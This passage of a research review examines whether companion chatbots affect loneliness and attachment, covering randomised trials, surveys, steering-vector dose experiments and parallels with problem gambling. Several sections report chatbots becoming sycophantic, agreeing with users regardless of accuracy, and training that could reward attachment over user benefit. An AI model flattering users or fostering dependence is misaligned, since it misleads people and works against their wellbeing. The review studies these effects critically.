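Users did not choose when the updates came, so an update is a better test than comparing people who leave a chatbot with people who stay. The updates are good evidence that some users had become attached, but forum posts are a poor substitute for measuring the same people before and after. Suppose 100 people each post once in a forum before an update, and 13 of the posts are negative. If those 100 feel and post the same way afterwards, and 40 people who had never posted arrive to complain, 53 of 140 posts will be negative. That is 38%,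 the same share as in the Replika forum. Researchers could check whether new posters caused the rise by following only the accounts that posted both before and after.

Researchers also had no unaffected group for comparison. The Replika update followed concerns raised by Italy's data protection authority, but the company applied it to users in other countries too. If only Italian users had lost the feature, researchers could have compared them with users elsewhere over the same weeks.

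Grief also does not show that the chatbot had been bad for the user, since distress at separation is normal in a close bond. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can bring security and support, and that the danger is how vulnerable it leaves users to a company's decisions. The posts covered only the 30 days after each update, so they cannot show whether the distress lasted.

### Why do the trials disagree?

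Put side by side, the trials seem to contradict one another:

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 weeks | Human peer or journal | Fell only with a human peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference |
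| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Higher with daily AI conversations |
| Lu and Guo | 120 severely lonely students | 5 months | Campus support | Lower with Replika |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the comparison groups. Guingrich and Graziano compared ten minutes with Replika to ten minutes of word games, so they could not have detected a loss of time with friends if both activities caused it equally. The French comparison group kept their usual evenings, so any loss of time with people counted against the chatbot. All three results could be correct, because a chatbot may be as good as a word game, worse than an ordinary evening and much worse than a new friend.

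How lonely people are at the start could also affect the results. A severely lonely student may spend little time with friends that a chatbot could displace, and their high loneliness score has more room to fall. Most people in a general sample of French adults have more social contact to lose. This would explain why Lu and Guo found a benefit and Fréget and colleagues found harm, but the two trials also differed in country, age, chatbot, length and comparison group. A fair test would compare the effects on lonely and less lonely people within one trial.

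Most people who use companion chatbots chose to, but trials often assign chatbots to people who would never have chosen one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Of the 944 people in the final analysis, 529 talked to an AI and 415 to another participant. Only those who had preferred an AI rated its support as better than a human's. Preference could also change how chatbots affect loneliness. Researchers could test this in longer trials by recording each person's preference before assigning them.

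Using a chatbot can also change whether people prefer to talk to AI or humans, which would itself be a cumulative effect. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in the four-week trial of 981 people, and found that daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Loneliness did not differ significantly between conditions in that trial, so people's willingness to turn to a chatbot may change before their loneliness does. But preferring a chatbot on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean seeing friends less.

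Trial length alone doesn't explain why the results differ. The French trial and the one by Fang and colleagues both lasted four weeks but reached different results. The five-month trial found a benefit, which counts against the idea that harm always appears with time, but its participants were so unusual that its result is weak evidence about other users.

To see whether benefits or harms build up, researchers need to follow the same randomly assigned groups for longer. They could offer a random half of new users free access to a companion chatbot for six months and survey everyone monthly. They could then ask a random half of the people still using it to stop, and continue the surveys for another six months to see how much of the benefit or harm disappears.

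Keeping the comparison group away from chatbots for that long would be difficult. Suppose regular use raises loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 80% of the chatbot group use one regularly and 30% of the comparison group start doing so on their own. The difference between the groups would be 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it than if everyone had stuck to their assigned group. This problem will get worse as non-users become rarer, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation experiments to become more important. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how much harm in the monthly surveys would lead them to end the trial early.

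## Does a more relationship-seeking chatbot have larger effects, and do they grow with repetition?

Most of the trials so far compared using a chatbot with doing something else. Kirk and colleagues had everyone talk to a chatbot and varied how strongly it sought a relationship. Their trial can therefore show whether a more relationship-seeking chatbot has larger effects, and it offers some evidence about whether those effects build up over a month.

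### How to set the dose

By relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues mean behaviour such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had life experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. They controlled it with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

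new activations = old activations + *λv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a positive dose makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative dose makes it colder and more formal. To find *v*, the researchers used about 15,900 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

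The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm, because users can override instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, instructed chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, though this test used somewhat stronger steering than the trial did.

In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. But higher doses also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they were right. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

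### What happened over four weeks

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. A random half discussed emotional topics, such as health and relationships, while the others debated UK policy. The researchers also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

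The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster at higher ones |
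| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster at higher ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end, adjusting for the start |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

A more relationship-seeking chatbot had larger effects on most of these outcomes, but only some of the effects grew with repetition. The largest, on seeing the chatbot as a friend, was already present after a week. The warm chatbot's lead in engagement shrank because its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session as people tired of it, while the cold chatbot's ratings rose by slightly more, 0.19 points, as people came to like it better.

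The sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call "separation distress", rose by about 1.9 points a week overall. Their estimates imply a rise of roughly 1.3 points a week at a dose of −1 and 2.5 at a dose of 1, so people became more attached even to a cold chatbot.

People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Memory mostly made little difference, although people clearly noticed it.

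This attachment did not come with better health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and another for social health. A higher dose changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are consistent with only small effects of the dose within four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the warmer chatbot, but this advantage also faded.

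Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). But people who had emotional conversations were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who debated policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations meant a missed benefit more than a direct harm. This result is odd, and the two studies recruited participants separately, so it needs to be replicated before anyone recommends policy debates to improve emotional health.

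### The strongest dose was not the most powerful

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. To allow for such a peak, the researchers fitted a dose-response curve of the form:

effect = *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

Suppose the three coefficients are 10, −6 and −4. The effect relative to a dose of 0 is then −12 at a dose of −1, −6 at −0.5, 3 at 0.5 and 0 at 1. Researchers who tested only doses of 0 and 1 would conclude that relationship-seeking has no effect.

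Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at high doses to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in the same way. The trial did not test this explanation, and its five doses located the peak only roughly. Still, a developer who toned down an extremely affectionate chatbot could make people more attached to it.

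In the researchers' comparison of 100 models, the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so many chatbots may already be close to the peak. Newer models could be on either side of it.

As a measure of behaviour, the researchers let participants choose at the end of the month whether to leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest at moderately positive doses. It was also raised at the coldest dose, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, so saying goodbye is an imperfect sign of affection. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but that figure is an odds ratio. It implies rates of about 44% and 28%, which makes people roughly one and a half times as likely to say goodbye after a month.

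### When liking and wanting separate

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the pull towards it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the two depend on different brain processes. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas stopped seeking food, but still showed normal signs of pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug, so they want it more even if they don't enjoy it more.

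The theory was originally about drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now think that something similar happens in some people with behavioural addictions, including compulsive gamblers. To look for a similar split among chatbot users, Kirk and colleagues estimated two slopes for each participant. One was for liking, based on how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, and the other was for wanting, based on separation distress. They then sorted people by whether each slope went up or down:

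| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

This is simpler than the trajectory models used in gaming research, which derive groups from the data. Here the researchers set the four groups in advance, and in the main analysis even a tiny slope counted as a rise or a fall.

They describe the 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of "dependency formation". That label goes too far, because participants could fit this statistical pattern without losing control of their use or neglecting anything. The percentage is also not surprisingly high. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. The lower figure means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

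The measures also fit the theory only loosely. Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting something from the distress of going without it, and sadness at the end of a conversation is closer to that distress. They also stress that liking need not fall. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem increasingly wanted alcohol but liked it as much as before. A chatbot user with the same pattern, except for a very slight rise in liking, would be counted in the table among those whose liking and wanting both rose.

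### How many people does it take to produce one extra case?

The more useful question is whether the dose changed how many people fitted the dependency pattern, because the researchers assigned the dose at random. They expressed the answer as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

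The odds of showing the pattern were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking chatbots as with relationship-avoiding ones. To turn this odds ratio into a number of people, one also needs the risk in the comparison group. Suppose it is 20%:

1. The odds without exposure are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. The odds with exposure are 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.
3. The risk with exposure is 0.32 / 1.32 = 24.2%.
4. The difference in risk is 4.2 percentage points, and 1 / 0.042 is about 24.

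When 21% of the comparison group are affected, it takes 23 people to produce one extra case, which is the figure Kirk and colleagues report. If only 1% were affected, the same odds ratio would mean it takes about 360 people.

The figure of 23 is also imprecise. The reported significance level implies a plausible range for the odds ratio of about 1.0 to 1.6, which corresponds to anywhere from no extra cases to one extra case for every 11 people.

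Combining a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional conversation gave a number needed to harm of 11, compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot that debated policy. This evidence is stronger, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 40. The combined effect is about the sum of the two separate effects, since each alone had a number needed to harm of 23, and 1/23 + 1/23 is 1/11.5. Kirk and colleagues say that the effect "strengthens considerably" when the two are combined, but there is no sign here that either one increases the effect of the other.

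Neither number compares using a chatbot with not using one, and the "harm" is the statistical pattern. One extra person in every 23 feeling a little sadder on Fridays and a little more bored is a much smaller problem than one extra stroke for every 23 patients taking a medicine, unless the sadness or boredom leads to something worse later.

### How much of this came from repetition?

Participants were randomly assigned a dose but not a number of conversations, so the best evidence about repetition comes from comparing how groups with different doses changed over the same month. The shrinking lead in engagement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Separation distress rose faster at higher doses, but this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

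Comparing the four-week trial with the single-session study is riskier. People with a month of exposure to a relationship-seeking chatbot were more interested in future AI companionship and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single session had no significant effect on either. But people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. The four-week group also answered at the end of a month of conversations, while the single-session group answered after a month without any, so the difference could come from how recent the last conversation was. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one session or twenty, with everyone's last session on the same day.

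Distress also rose mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Each Friday they rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The statement described a bigger loss on the last Friday, because the conversations were ending for good instead of resuming on Monday, as they had in earlier weeks.

That could affect the individual slopes too. If someone scores 30 for sadness in each of the first three weeks and 40 in the last, a straight line through the scores rises by 3 points a week. This person would count as wanting the chatbot more, although their score didn't change until the goodbye. Leaving out the fourth week could test for this, as could telling a random half of participants that they could keep the chatbot.

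The trial was also short, at four weeks. Its twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes, which some companion users would reach in a weekend. Zhang and colleagues waited about a year between their surveys of Character.AI users, though without random assignment. The four-week trial is good evidence that a relationship-seeking chatbot creates attachment quickly, but it cannot show whether that attachment later fades, settles or becomes problematic use.

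### Do other trials find the same thing?

Two trials published in 2026 support parts of this picture. In the first, the four-week ChatGPT trial analyzed by Shi and colleagues, the share of people who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal topics. It stayed at about 20% among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversation with AI increases demand for more of it.

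They also found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. That resembles a dose effect, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of affection, and people who were already warming to AI may have prompted more of it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that AI support is "path-dependent", meaning that using it once makes a person more likely to turn to it again. Its most direct evidence comes from this same trial, so the paper is not separate confirmation.

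In the second trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to either of the others, but the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. This resembles the UK result, where a warmer chatbot briefly improved people's mood but not their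 emotional health.

The UK trial's measures of loneliness and social contact might not detect a fall in social satisfaction like this one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI that understands people effortlessly makes friends seem like hard work. But the difference is small, and the study used dilemmas where flattery could do the most damage, such as whether to end a friendship. Everyday conversations might have less effect. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then persisted, so it is better evidence of a quick effect than of a growing one.

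The trials found different changes in how understood people felt. In the UK trial, this feeling declined over the month, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that people came to want a relationship that gave them less and less. In the American trial, it rose slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, even though neither remembered past conversations. Half of the UK participants were debating policy, which may partly explain the difference. Until someone uses the same chatbot and questions in both settings, it is too early to conclude that chatbot relationships generally give people less over time.

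### What this means for training on immediate preferences

The best-supported lesson for developers is that first impressions overstate how much people will go on enjoying a warm chatbot. Suppose a warm version scores 11 points higher on engagement than a plain one after the first session but only 4 points higher after the twentieth, and it makes mistakes that the developer considers as bad as losing 6 points. A developer who relied on single-session ratings, as is usual in training, would choose the warm version, even though by the twentieth session its lead no longer makes up for its mistakes.

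Kirk and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why chatbots have become so sociable. Their trial supports one step of that argument, but they did not test the explanation directly by training one chatbot on early ratings and another on late ones and comparing the results.

Collecting ratings later would solve only part of the problem. The warm chatbot still had higher ratings after twenty sessions, and using it had increased people's desire for AI companionship. A developer who waited a month and then asked people what they wanted would partly measure a preference the chatbot had created. Training on how often people come back would be worse, since it could reward attachment whether or not the user benefits.

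Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained to support users' long-term wellbeing, using delayed outcomes such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would, and they could overrule its objections. This would avoid forcing a stern chatbot on people who don't want one.

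The proposal's weakness is that people have to choose the mode. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three of their unlabeled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. An optional mode might therefore attract mainly people who already welcome disagreement. Developers would also need to improve the default version, which everyone else will keep using.

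## Which users are most vulnerable, and how can a study tell?

A trial can correctly find no average effect even though the chatbot harmed some participants. To identify those people, researchers look for moderators, which are characteristics that change the size or direction of the effect, such as how lonely people were at the start. Gambling researchers have found fairly consistent risk factors for problem gambling. The evidence on chatbots is newer and contradictory. Some studies suggest that lonely people benefit most, and others that they are at greatest risk.

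### How to test for a moderator

The usual test adds a product term to a regression:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁(use) + *b*₂(trait) + *b*₃(use × trait)

Suppose *y* is loneliness after six months, "use" is 1 for people randomly assigned a chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and "trait" is 1 for people who started with few friends and 0 for those with many. Then *b*₁ is the chatbot's effect on people with many friends, and *b*₂ is how much lonelier people with few friends are without a chatbot. The moderator effect is *b*₃, the difference between the chatbot's effects on the two groups. With invented values of 35, −3, 15 and 6 for the four coefficients, the scores are:

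| | No chatbot | Chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many friends | 35 | 32 | −3 |
| Few friends | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Everyone, if the groups are equal in size | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0 |

Only *b*₃ shows that the chatbot affects people with few friends differently. It is easy to confuse with *b*₂ because people with few friends are lonelier in both columns, so they would look vulnerable in any survey.

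Another common mistake is to test each group separately and compare whether the results are statistically significant. If a chatbot raises loneliness by 3 points in one group (plausible range 0.5 to 5.5) and by 2 points in another (−0.5 to 4.5), only the first result is significant. But the two effects differ by just 1 point, which could easily be chance.

### Why moderators need such large studies

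A moderator effect is the difference between the effects in two groups of users, so it contains the random error of both. In a trial of *N* people with two equal arms, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the trait that defines the groups also splits people evenly, each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Subtracting one effect from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, giving 4σ/√*N*, twice the standard error of the average effect.

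The error in estimating the moderator effect is therefore twice as large as for the average effect. If the moderator effect is also half the size of the average effect, the ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the moderator effect as reliably as the average effect.

These are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each result at the 5% significance level:

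| Result to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 standard deviations | 800 |
| Effects of 0.25 and 0.15 in two equal groups | 12,500 |
| The same two effects, if one group is a tenth of the sample | 35,000 |
| Effects of +0.2 and −0.2 in two equal groups | 800 |

Effects that completely reverse from one group of users to another are much easier to detect than effects that differ only in size. Of the chatbot trials described so far, only the French one, with 12,365 participants, comes close to the sample size in the second row. The others had about 2,000 people or fewer, so they could have missed quite large differences between users.

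Researchers should also avoid testing every trait they recorded. If they test 20 independent traits that make no difference, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. They should choose a few traits in advance and measure them before people start using the chatbot, because use can change them. In the follow-up survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, so someone could become part of a "vulnerable" group during the study.

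### Who develops a gambling problem?

In the Massachusetts cohort, Williams and colleagues found 67 variables linked to both current and future problem gambling. When they put the variables into joint models, 17 still predicted both.

The strongest predictors were related to gambling itself, including betting often, betting on many kinds of game, losing large amounts, having had a big win in the past year, and believing fallacies, such as the idea that a losing number is "due". The other predictors, in order of importance, were impulsivity, recent financial or property troubles, unhappiness, low household income, being male, past problems with drugs or alcohol, and antisocial traits. No single variable came close to separating the people who developed problems from those who didn't.

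The Canadian results were similar. *Etiology of problem gambling in Canada* (2023) reports on 10,119 gamblers who answered a questionnaire in both 2018 and 2019. Out of 108 variables, the strongest predictors were again related to gambling, including playing slot machines and having family or friends with gambling problems. Impulsivity and low income came next.

The researchers also asked 1,261 people what had caused their problems. Most gave a single psychological reason, such as boredom, stress, poor self-control or wanting to win money. Chatbot researchers who rely on users' own explanations may likewise hear about loneliness or stress but little about income or product design.

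The factors that start a problem may not be the ones that keep it going. Williams and colleagues conclude from earlier cohorts that gambling-related variables mostly predict a first episode, while personality and mental illness play a larger part in whether it continues or returns. In their own cohort, problem gamblers were more likely to recover by the next wave if they had no earlier gambling problems, were less impulsive, believed fewer fallacies and had won less in a single day. A chatbot study should therefore analyse the start of problematic use separately from recovery.

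### Three routes into the same problem

People may also develop the same problem in different ways. In 2002 the psychologists Blaszczynski and Nower proposed three pathways into problem gambling. Some gamblers are otherwise well and develop a problem through habit and the rewards of the game. Others are emotionally vulnerable and gamble to escape distress. A third group is impulsive and antisocial, and struggles to control other behaviors as well as gambling.

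*An evaluation of the pathways model of problem gambling* tested this on 125 people in the Quinte study who had become problem gamblers for the first time. Latent class analysis found three groups that partly matched the theory. The impulsive group was fairly clear, but the emotionally vulnerable group was hard to tell apart from the otherwise healthy one, and neither anxiety nor depression significantly predicted which of the two a person belonged to. With so few people, the analysis could easily have missed real differences.

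People might come to use companion chatbots regularly for different reasons. One user might slip into a nightly habit because the chatbot is always pleasant, while another uses it to get through a depression. A limit on late-night use might be enough for the habitual user but could leave the depressed user with no comfort. Nobody has tested this idea on chatbot users, but it is a good reason for studies to record why people began using them.

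### Predicting harm is easier than explaining it

A characteristic can predict harm without causing it. Being a problem gambler this year strongly predicts being one next year, but it doesn't explain how the problem began. A predictor like this is enough for deciding whom to offer help, but researchers need to know the causes to decide what to change.

A big win is a more promising candidate for a cause, because wins are almost random among people who place the same bets equally often. Belief in fallacies may also be a cause. Researchers could test this by correcting the beliefs of a random half of gamblers and seeing whether fewer of them develop problems than in the other half.

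A variable that drops out of a joint model may still be a cause. If depression leads people to gamble more, and heavier gambling then causes problems, adjusting for the amount of gambling hides this effect of depression. The 50 variables that dropped out of the Massachusetts models may therefore include real causes.

Chatbot use at 3 a.m. might be a good marker that a user is struggling. But if insomnia causes both the late use and the low mood, blocking the chatbot at night would improve neither sleep nor mood. A developer could test this by blocking night-time use for a randomly chosen group of users.

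### What surveys of chatbot users have found

Four studies directly address who benefits from companion chatbots and who is harmed. All four are cross-sectional (they surveyed people only once), so none can show whether the chatbot changed anyone.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) reports the 2025 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they told the chatbots more about themselves. People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing, and the difference was larger among those who disclosed more.

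That last result was significant only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main purpose. It was much smaller when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship instead. People in distress also have more to disclose. Of the highly personal conversations that users donated, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, so low wellbeing could cause the disclosure rather than result from it.

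The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was not clearly stronger among people with small social networks. The estimated moderator effect was 0.07, with a plausible range of −0.14 to 0.28, which is wide compared with the average link between use and wellbeing in the same model (−0.22).

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which intense chatbot use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing. The regression in the preprint shows why this is misleading. It implies the following levels of wellbeing, compared with a user who is average in both respects ("low" and "high" mean one standard deviation from the average):

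| | Low intensity of use | High intensity of use |
|---|---|---|
| Small social network | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large social network | +0.37 | +0.65 |

Among people with small networks, intense users had higher wellbeing than less intense users, and this difference was bigger than among well-connected people. Intense users with small networks had lower wellbeing than people with large networks, but treating that as evidence of harm from intense use again confuses *b*₂ with *b*₃. The table does not support the claim that intense use harms isolated people. It also does not show that intense use helps them, since happier people may use chatbots more.

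Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. The researchers also sorted users into seven profiles. In the preprint, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), 18% were "fulfilled dependent users", who used chatbots heavily and were less lonely than average, and 15% were "lonely light users".

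The profiles are weak evidence about who is vulnerable, because the method, *k*-means clustering, produces however many groups researchers ask for.

The clearest sign of benefit for isolated people comes from Guangzhou in China. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports on 427 people aged 60 or over, 168 of whom had used AI for companionship in the past three months. The researchers used the moderator equation above, with scores on the Lubben scale of human contact as the trait. After adjustment for age, health, income and other circumstances, the predicted loneliness scores on a scale from 3 to 9 were:

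| Human contact (0 to 30) | Non-users | Users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

Users were less lonely than non-users at every level of human contact, and the gap was largest among people with the fewest contacts. The loneliness scale may partly explain this pattern, because well-connected people score closer to its minimum of 3, so their scores have less room to differ.

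Users who depended more on AI were lonelier, by 0.75 points for each point on a five-point dependence scale. So users as a group could be less lonely than non-users even though the most dependent users were not.

For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese adults, mostly users of companion apps. People who felt that the AI met their psychological needs, such as feeling accepted, reported more problematic dependence. This link was stronger among lonelier people (a standardised slope of about 0.41) than among less lonely people (0.23).

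The results are weaker than the title suggests. The moderator effect explained less than 1% of the variation in dependence. It was smaller and not statistically significant among users of the five named companion platforms, and strongest among the 83 people who used some other product. A direct test showed that the difference between these two groups was unlikely to be due to chance. Attachment anxiety, or worry about being abandoned, gave almost the same result as loneliness, so it is unclear which trait matters. The dependence scale also included the statement that the AI "really understands me as a person", which a satisfied user could endorse without any loss of control over their use.

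### Do lonely people gain most or lose most?

Two older theories about communication technology make opposite predictions about who benefits most. Compensation theory holds that people who lack company gain most from a substitute. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes the alternative as the "rich get richer" view, which holds that people with plenty of social resources gain most from new technology.

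The Guangzhou survey fits the compensation view. So does a large Japanese survey cited by Liu, Shih and colleagues, in which the link between AI companions and higher wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. Lu and Guo's five-month trial also fits, but it included only severely lonely students, so it couldn't compare them with less lonely ones. The Character.AI survey and the Chinese study of dependence are the main evidence for the opposite view.

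Separating the outcomes resolves some of this conflict, because a lonely person could get more relief from a chatbot than other people do and also become more dependent on it. But studies of loneliness and wellbeing still have conflicting results, for at least three possible reasons.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when measured again, can make lonely people appear to benefit even if the chatbot has no effect. If the average loneliness score is 40 and scores a month apart correlate at 0.7, people who start at 60 will average 54 a month later, and people who start at 30 will average 33. A researcher without a comparison group would conclude that the chatbot helped lonely people and made the others lonelier.

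Regression to the mean cannot explain why the surveys conflict with Lu and Guo's results. The surveys measured people only once, so they contain no change over time. Lu and Guo had a randomised comparison group, whose scores would have regressed just as much.

**Different time spans** could explain the conflicting findings if relief comes early and harm comes late. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University that supports this idea. The paper, *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026), combined an analysis of social media posts with 18 interviews. Users' posts came to include more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also about other people. In the interviews, users described both practising social skills and withdrawing from others.

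Posts are an indirect measure of how someone feels, and people may start using a companion chatbot just as their life is getting worse. The trials do not fully fit the idea either, since the longest found a benefit and a four-week one found harm. To test it properly, researchers would have to estimate how much the difference between lonely and less lonely users changes over time, which requires several waves of data collection and an even larger sample.

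Selection into use is the most convincing of the three explanations because it affects every one of the surveys and can bias them in either direction. In the Character.AI survey, people may have sought companionship because they were already unhappy, which would make companionship look harmful. In Guangzhou, the bias could have run the other way, because users were better educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users.

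People who gain nothing from a chatbot also tend to stop using it. If 100 isolated people tried a chatbot that changed nobody's loneliness, the 50 who scored 5 on a loneliness scale might enjoy it and continue, while the 50 who scored 7 might find it pointless and stop. A survey several months later would find that isolated users were 2 points less lonely than isolated non-users.

A randomized trial could test the three explanations. Researchers could recruit equal numbers of lonely and less lonely people who have never used a companion chatbot, randomly assign half of each group to use one, and measure everyone's loneliness and dependence for at least six months. If the chatbot helps one group by 0.2 standard deviations and harms the other by the same amount, about 800 people completing the trial would be enough to detect the difference.

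### Could companion chatbots widen social inequality?

In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan ask who benefits from AI companions and who bears the risks. They think the usual debate about whether the companions are good or bad is misguided. As SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) explains their argument, people with many friends can use a chatbot to rehearse conversations that they go on to have with people. The chatbot is more likely to replace human company for isolated people, because they have fewer such conversations ahead of them. Zhang Qiyang warns that without safeguards, those who most need human support will be the most exposed to harm.

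The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In the Guangzhou survey, loneliness scores differed by 1.3 points between non-users with little human contact (a score of 12) and those with plenty (a score of 20). Among users, the difference was only 0.4 points. If chatbot use caused the smaller difference, it would be narrowing the gap.

A chatbot can also increase inequality without harming anyone. If it made well-connected people 4 points less lonely and isolated people 1 point less lonely, the gap would widen by 3 points, but taking the chatbot away would leave both groups lonelier. A study of inequality should report the effect on each group as well as the gap between them.

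### The people whom trials leave out

Adolescents are among the most frequent users of companion chatbots but among the least studied in trials. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, as AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out. Teenagers are still learning how to make and keep friends, so results from adults may not apply to them.

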